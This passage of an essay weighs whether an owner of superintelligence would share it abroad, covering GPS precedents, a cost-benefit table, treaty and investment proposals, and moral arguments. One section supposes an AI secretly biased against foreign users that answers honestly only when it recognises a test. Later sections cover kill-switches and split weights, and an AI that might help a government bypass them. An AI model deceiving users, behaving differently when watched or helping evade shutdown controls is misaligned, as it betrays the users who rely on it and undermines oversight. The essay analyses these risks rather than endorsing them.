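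Whether it is acceptable for 10 harmful users to get through screening depends on what one of them could do. An enemy with accurate GPS could aim a missile somewhat better. Someone who got a superintelligence to design a virus might kill people in every country. The owner would therefore have to worry about the worst user who got through, even if the average foreign user did no harm. Governments are also harder to screen than criminals, because a ministry can be an ordinary customer for years and become an enemy after it has learned what it needed.

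A provider also cannot refuse service to someone running a stolen copy. Porteous and Kaplan concede that AI has no single chokepoint like the one GPS had, because more than a dozen developers have models not far behind the best. The lack of a chokepoint would matter less as the owner of a superintelligence increased its lead, because a user it turned away would find nothing comparable elsewhere.

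They also compare today's AI safeguards to the deliberate error in civilian GPS. Both make a system perform worse in certain ways but leave its underlying ability intact. Encryption, which withheld the military signal altogether, proved much harder to defeat. The comparison suggests that a system's owner should keep the most dangerous capabilities out of the public version entirely, if it can find a way to separate them.

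A superintelligence might do the screening itself, far better than the classifiers of 2026. It might notice a weapons project spread over a hundred innocent-looking accounts. Sharing could even reduce harm to the owner. Dennis and colleagues give as examples AI that defends computer networks or detects disease outbreaks, since attacks and epidemics cross borders. The United States already shares data on satellite positions with other countries, including China, to prevent collisions.

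Nobody has yet demonstrated targeted denial for AI in the way the Pentagon demonstrated GPS jamming before May 2000. Porteous and Kaplan complain that research into lasting controls is funded and scheduled like a side project. Kaplan works for a venture capital firm that invests in national security start-ups, some of which might profit from such research, but the complaint fits how quickly officials resorted to a blanket order in June 2026. If governments repeat the GPS sequence, they will keep broad limits until narrower ones work.

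### A much stronger hold over other countries

A country that lost GPS in 2000 would still have had maps, radio beacons and Russian satellites. Losing access to a foreign superintelligence would do far more harm if it ran the country's hospitals, power grid and air defences. The effect on the owner's incentives depends on whether it hands out copies or hosts the system. Handing out copies would give away the power to cut other countries off, while hosting would increase that power with every country that came to rely on the system, so *L* could even be negative for a hosted service.

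Foreign governments would notice this too. Dennis and colleagues warn that the owner could attach conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models, and that a country could end up more vulnerable than before if it planned around benefits that were later withdrawn. International promises are hard to enforce, and the record on foreign aid is poor. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7% of national income.

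A country that wants leverage would therefore have reason to provide the service for only short periods at a time, as President Johnson did with grain shipments to India. Countries that could afford an alternative would have reason to refuse such a service, as Europe did when it built Galileo, while those that could not would probably accept it.

### Months instead of decades

The US government took 27 years from the founding of GPS to give civilians its full accuracy. Porteous and Kaplan note that GPS stayed largely the same for more than a decade, while AI models improve almost every month.

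Superintelligence might be opened sooner than earlier technologies because rivals could catch up quickly. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If officials reviewed a model for 14 months, as the Pentagon's working groups did before recommending an end to the deliberate GPS error, Chinese models would catch up with it halfway through the review. Governments have often opened technologies after secrecy stopped working, and with so short a lead, it would stop working soon.

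But seven months might not stay a short lead. Forethought considers a scenario in which AI algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that pace, a seven-month lead would mean algorithms about 800 times more efficient (100,000 raised to the power 7/12). A government that needed foreign customers when it began a review could have stopped needing them by the time it finished.

Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind in such a period. The outcome would then depend more on the judgement of the few people in key positions. Incentives are a better guide to what large organisations do over several years than to what a handful of people do in a month, so the historical cases would be less useful when the decision mattered most.

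### When companies own the models

Some of those people might not work for the government, because private companies build the leading models. This helps the argument at first, because a company normally wants to sell in as many countries as it can, so foreigners get access unless somebody stops it. If several companies compete, one that turns foreign customers away loses them to another.

However, a company whose AI could do most kinds of work might earn more by using it than by renting it out. For example, it could develop medicines itself instead of selling drug companies access to its AI. The state could also intervene. Bostrom notes that the US government can already control which foreigners receive technical information from defence contractors, limit foreign ownership of these firms and make them fill its orders first. He thinks AI companies may be more vulnerable to a government takeover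 than defence contractors, since they would employ few people, might earn enormous profits and could be blamed for lost jobs.

The export controls of June 2026 showed that the US government can also cut off foreign users of technology it doesn't own. A company's wish to sell abroad is therefore good evidence that foreigners will get access only if officials choose not to intervene, and they probably would intervene if a system could decide the outcome of a war.

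### A narrow lead and a decisive one

How these considerations add up depends above all on the size of the lead. The table applies the rule to a hosted service, with invented numbers:

| Term | Narrow lead | Decisive lead | Decisive lead, dangerous rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, returns from foreign use | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| *D*, discouraging rivals | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| *C*, cost of service | 2 | 3 | 3 |
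| *H*, harm from hostile use | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *L*, leverage lost | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Net gain from opening | +4 | −6 | +1 |

An owner with a narrow lead benefits from opening its system to foreign users, because it needs revenue and allies, and users it refuses can go to a competitor. This fits what American companies did for most of 2025 and 2026. An owner with a decisive lead can make for itself most of what foreign money would buy, and it can stop rivals from emerging rather than just discourage them. Its chips are also more valuable at home, and it loses more if foreigners use the system to catch up. The same government, still acting in its own interest, therefore keeps the system closed.

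In the last column the owner still has a decisive lead, but frightened rivals could attack the owner. If *D* also includes the value of discouraging an attack, it rises to 8 and opening again produces a small net gain. Even if abundant computing power reduced *C* to 0, the net gain in the middle column would still be −3.

The numbers are made up, so only the direction of these changes matters. Someone who expects foreign minerals and factories to remain essential could raise *S* enough to reverse the middle column as well. Still, the table is consistent with the suspicion of Dennis and colleagues that sharing may be most contentious when AI matters most strategically. The United States had a large lead in both communications satellites and the atomic bomb. It shared the satellites, which were of little use without foreign ground stations, but kept the bomb, which needed no foreign help to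 work.

### A technology with goals

Under the rule, a superintelligence is a service that its owner supplies or withholds. GPS fits that description because it has no goals. It shows a Pakistani driver's position, and the driver decides where to go. A superintelligence could also influence where its users decide to go.

Suppose the finance ministry of a small country uses a foreign superintelligence to prepare for trade talks with the country that built it. The ministry has full access and pays nothing, but the builder has trained the system to favour the builder's interests whenever they conflict with a user's. So the system gives the ministry slightly bad advice on tariffs, even though its advice on school budgets and tax collection is excellent.

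The ministry would find this bias hard to detect. Engineers could measure the deliberate error in GPS by comparing its readings with a surveyed point, but officials have no similar reference for checking advice on the best steel tariff. They could ask questions with known answers, but a system that recognised the test could answer honestly. They could also consult another country's AI, but it might be much less capable. Foreign use would therefore be a poor measure of whether the system serves foreigners, and a biased system might even do the most damage where people used it most.

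The problem goes further with a sovereign superintelligence, which acts on its own authority without waiting for commands. The US government could keep the error in GPS for years, watch what happened and then remove it. It lost nothing permanently by waiting, because a closed technology can usually be opened later. But once the builder of a sovereign had set its goals and started it, a later president who wanted to include foreigners might have no way to do so.

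A builder could try to keep the choice open by instructing the system to accept changes to its goals. That would make the system less of a sovereign, and someone would still have to decide whose changes it accepted. Foreigners who wanted protection from such a system would need to get their interests included in its goals before it began to act.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

Governments might agree to share the gains from superintelligence out of self-interest while they were unsure who would succeed. Suppose two countries are racing for a prize worth 100, and each values an amount *x* at √*x*, so each additional gain matters less than the last. Without a deal, each has an even chance of 100 or nothing, which it values at 0.5 × √100 = 5. Under a deal that gives the winner 90 and the loser 10, that rises to 0.5 × √90 + 0.5 × √10 ≈ 6.3. Both countries therefore prefer the deal, even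 though the winner keeps 90% of the prize.

After the race the winner would prefer to break it, since √100 is more than √90. A country already confident of winning has little reason to sign in the first place. If *p* is its chance of winning, the deal is better for it only if

√90 × *p* + √10 × (1 − *p*) > √100 × *p*,

or when *p* is below about 86%. Foreigners thus have to strike the bargain early and find some way to hold the winner to it. Two proposals for governing AGI try to do both.

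### Intelsat for AGI

In a 2025 report for Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat as a model for developing AGI, though they did not claim that a joint project was the right approach. They thought that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, which would give those allies more bargaining power.

Forethought's 2026 note, published as work in progress, adds a plan and a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their role in the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that this would make it easier for China to join. Members would hire one or more companies to build the system and ban other frontier AI training in their countries.

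| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Only countries would vote, in proportion to their shares. The other countries would together hold at most 48% of the votes, so the United States could decide most questions alone and could never be outvoted. Major decisions, including whether to deploy a system, whether to release its weights and what goals to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States would therefore need five partners, and any four founders could block a decision. The other countries would still have a vote on the system's goals, which no amount of access would give them.

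Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they stopped training frontier models. They would get cheap but restricted access, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would shut countries that kept training frontier models out of trade in AI. Forethought accepts that its choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population but thinks a small group may be the only feasible one.

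A joint project with allies would give Washington money, engineers and a secure supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or build a system of their own. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, but it thinks they probably won't expect one.

To stop the United States from taking over once the system worked, each founder's leaders would have switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could read them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

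These safeguards are weakest when the system is running, because chips need usable weights to produce answers. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and a government that seized them might try to copy the weights or cut the connection to the switches, perhaps with the superintelligence's help. Better hardware could make this harder. Involving nine governments would also give spies more targets, and Forethought itself lists weaker security and slower decisions among the drawbacks.

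The treaty would also be temporary, like the first Intelsat agreement, with a permanent one due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came sooner. Intelsat's foreign members could expect their bargaining position to improve with time, but the partners' position might weaken after AGI because their engineers and factories might matter less.

### Open global investment

Bostrom would rather rely on property law than on a new treaty. Under his open global investment model, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. Even a rival state could own a large stake, perhaps up to 20%. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

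The model relies on investors to defend it. A Chinese fund with billions in an American AI company would lose money if China sabotaged the company, as would American shareholders if Washington seized it. Bostrom also thinks companies could start using the model now, since many are already open to foreign investors, while a treaty might take years.

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than a project owned by the US government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone owns the same) to 1 (one person owns everything). Bostrom puts it at about 0.96 for a national project in which all Americans have equal stakes, and at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. These figures favour his model only slightly, and someone outside the US with no savings would own nothing under either arrangement unless a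 government or charity invested on their behalf.

Owning shares may not bring much influence either. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If a company issued 999 million one-vote shares and one million 1,000-vote shares, the 1,000-vote shares would hold a majority of the votes with 0.1% of the stock. Bostrom wants both profits and votes spread widely, but he would let companies restrict the shares with more votes to citizens of countries that accept certain rules on AI.

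He suggests that foreign governments hold digital keys to American data centres as a safeguard against seizure. Each government would regularly send a signed message, and the centres would stop if too few arrived. If nine governments held keys and the centres needed at least four messages, six governments would have to stay silent to halt them. Like Forethought's switches, the keys would deter the host only while it could not remove them.

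The host could also block exports without touching the shareholders' stakes. The order of June 2026 cut off every foreign user but took nothing from Anthropic's investors. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might restrict sales for military reasons, and that rivals might keep building their own systems even if they had invested heavily and trusted American promises. He claims only that investment might make those efforts less urgent or ambitious. He also intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. The model could influence who had a say when companies set a sovereign AI's goals, but dividends would not oblige the system to care about anyone.

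### What everyone is owed

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh address a different question. Their moral claim that everyone is entitled to benefit holds whatever the owner would prefer, and they offer five arguments for it:

- People sometimes need technology to secure human rights such as health and education, and the duty to provide it can pass to those who are able to help when governments fail.
- Sharing can do enormous good at a cost that is small beside the gain.
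- Life chances depend heavily on where a person is born, which is unfair, and spreading technology makes the world fairer.
- Every invention draws on knowledge and work from all over the world, so its makers owe something in return.
- The global economy imposes rules that treat many people unjustly, and those who profit from it share a duty to put this right.

Each of the five arguments can be disputed. The argument from human rights supports sharing only until people have what those rights require. Libertarians such as the philosopher Robert Nozick deny that people who passively benefit from public knowledge must pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers use that knowledge actively and on an industrial scale. They regard their conclusion as a strong reason to share the benefits, though other reasons may sometimes outweigh it. Inventors can deserve a larger share of the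 benefits than everyone else, but not an exclusive right to them.

They leave open how people should benefit, whether through markets, gifts or redistributed profits, and how to keep investment attractive. Entitling people to the benefits does not settle the question of investment, because people can have a right to something even when its holder would lose by giving it up. In December 1948 the United States voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, but Congress kept its ban on sharing civilian atomic technology until 1954.

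A moral claim can still affect what happens if voters, officials or engineers act on it, and it could matter a great deal if the people who set a sovereign's goals accepted it. Acting on it would also be easier if a superintelligence made its owners so rich that helping everyone cost them almost nothing. Bostrom imagines someone who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them, enough to give every living person ten solar systems. He doubts that this prospect would reassure governments much beforehand. Some want more than their rivals have, however much that is, and nobody knows how generous people would be after such a change.
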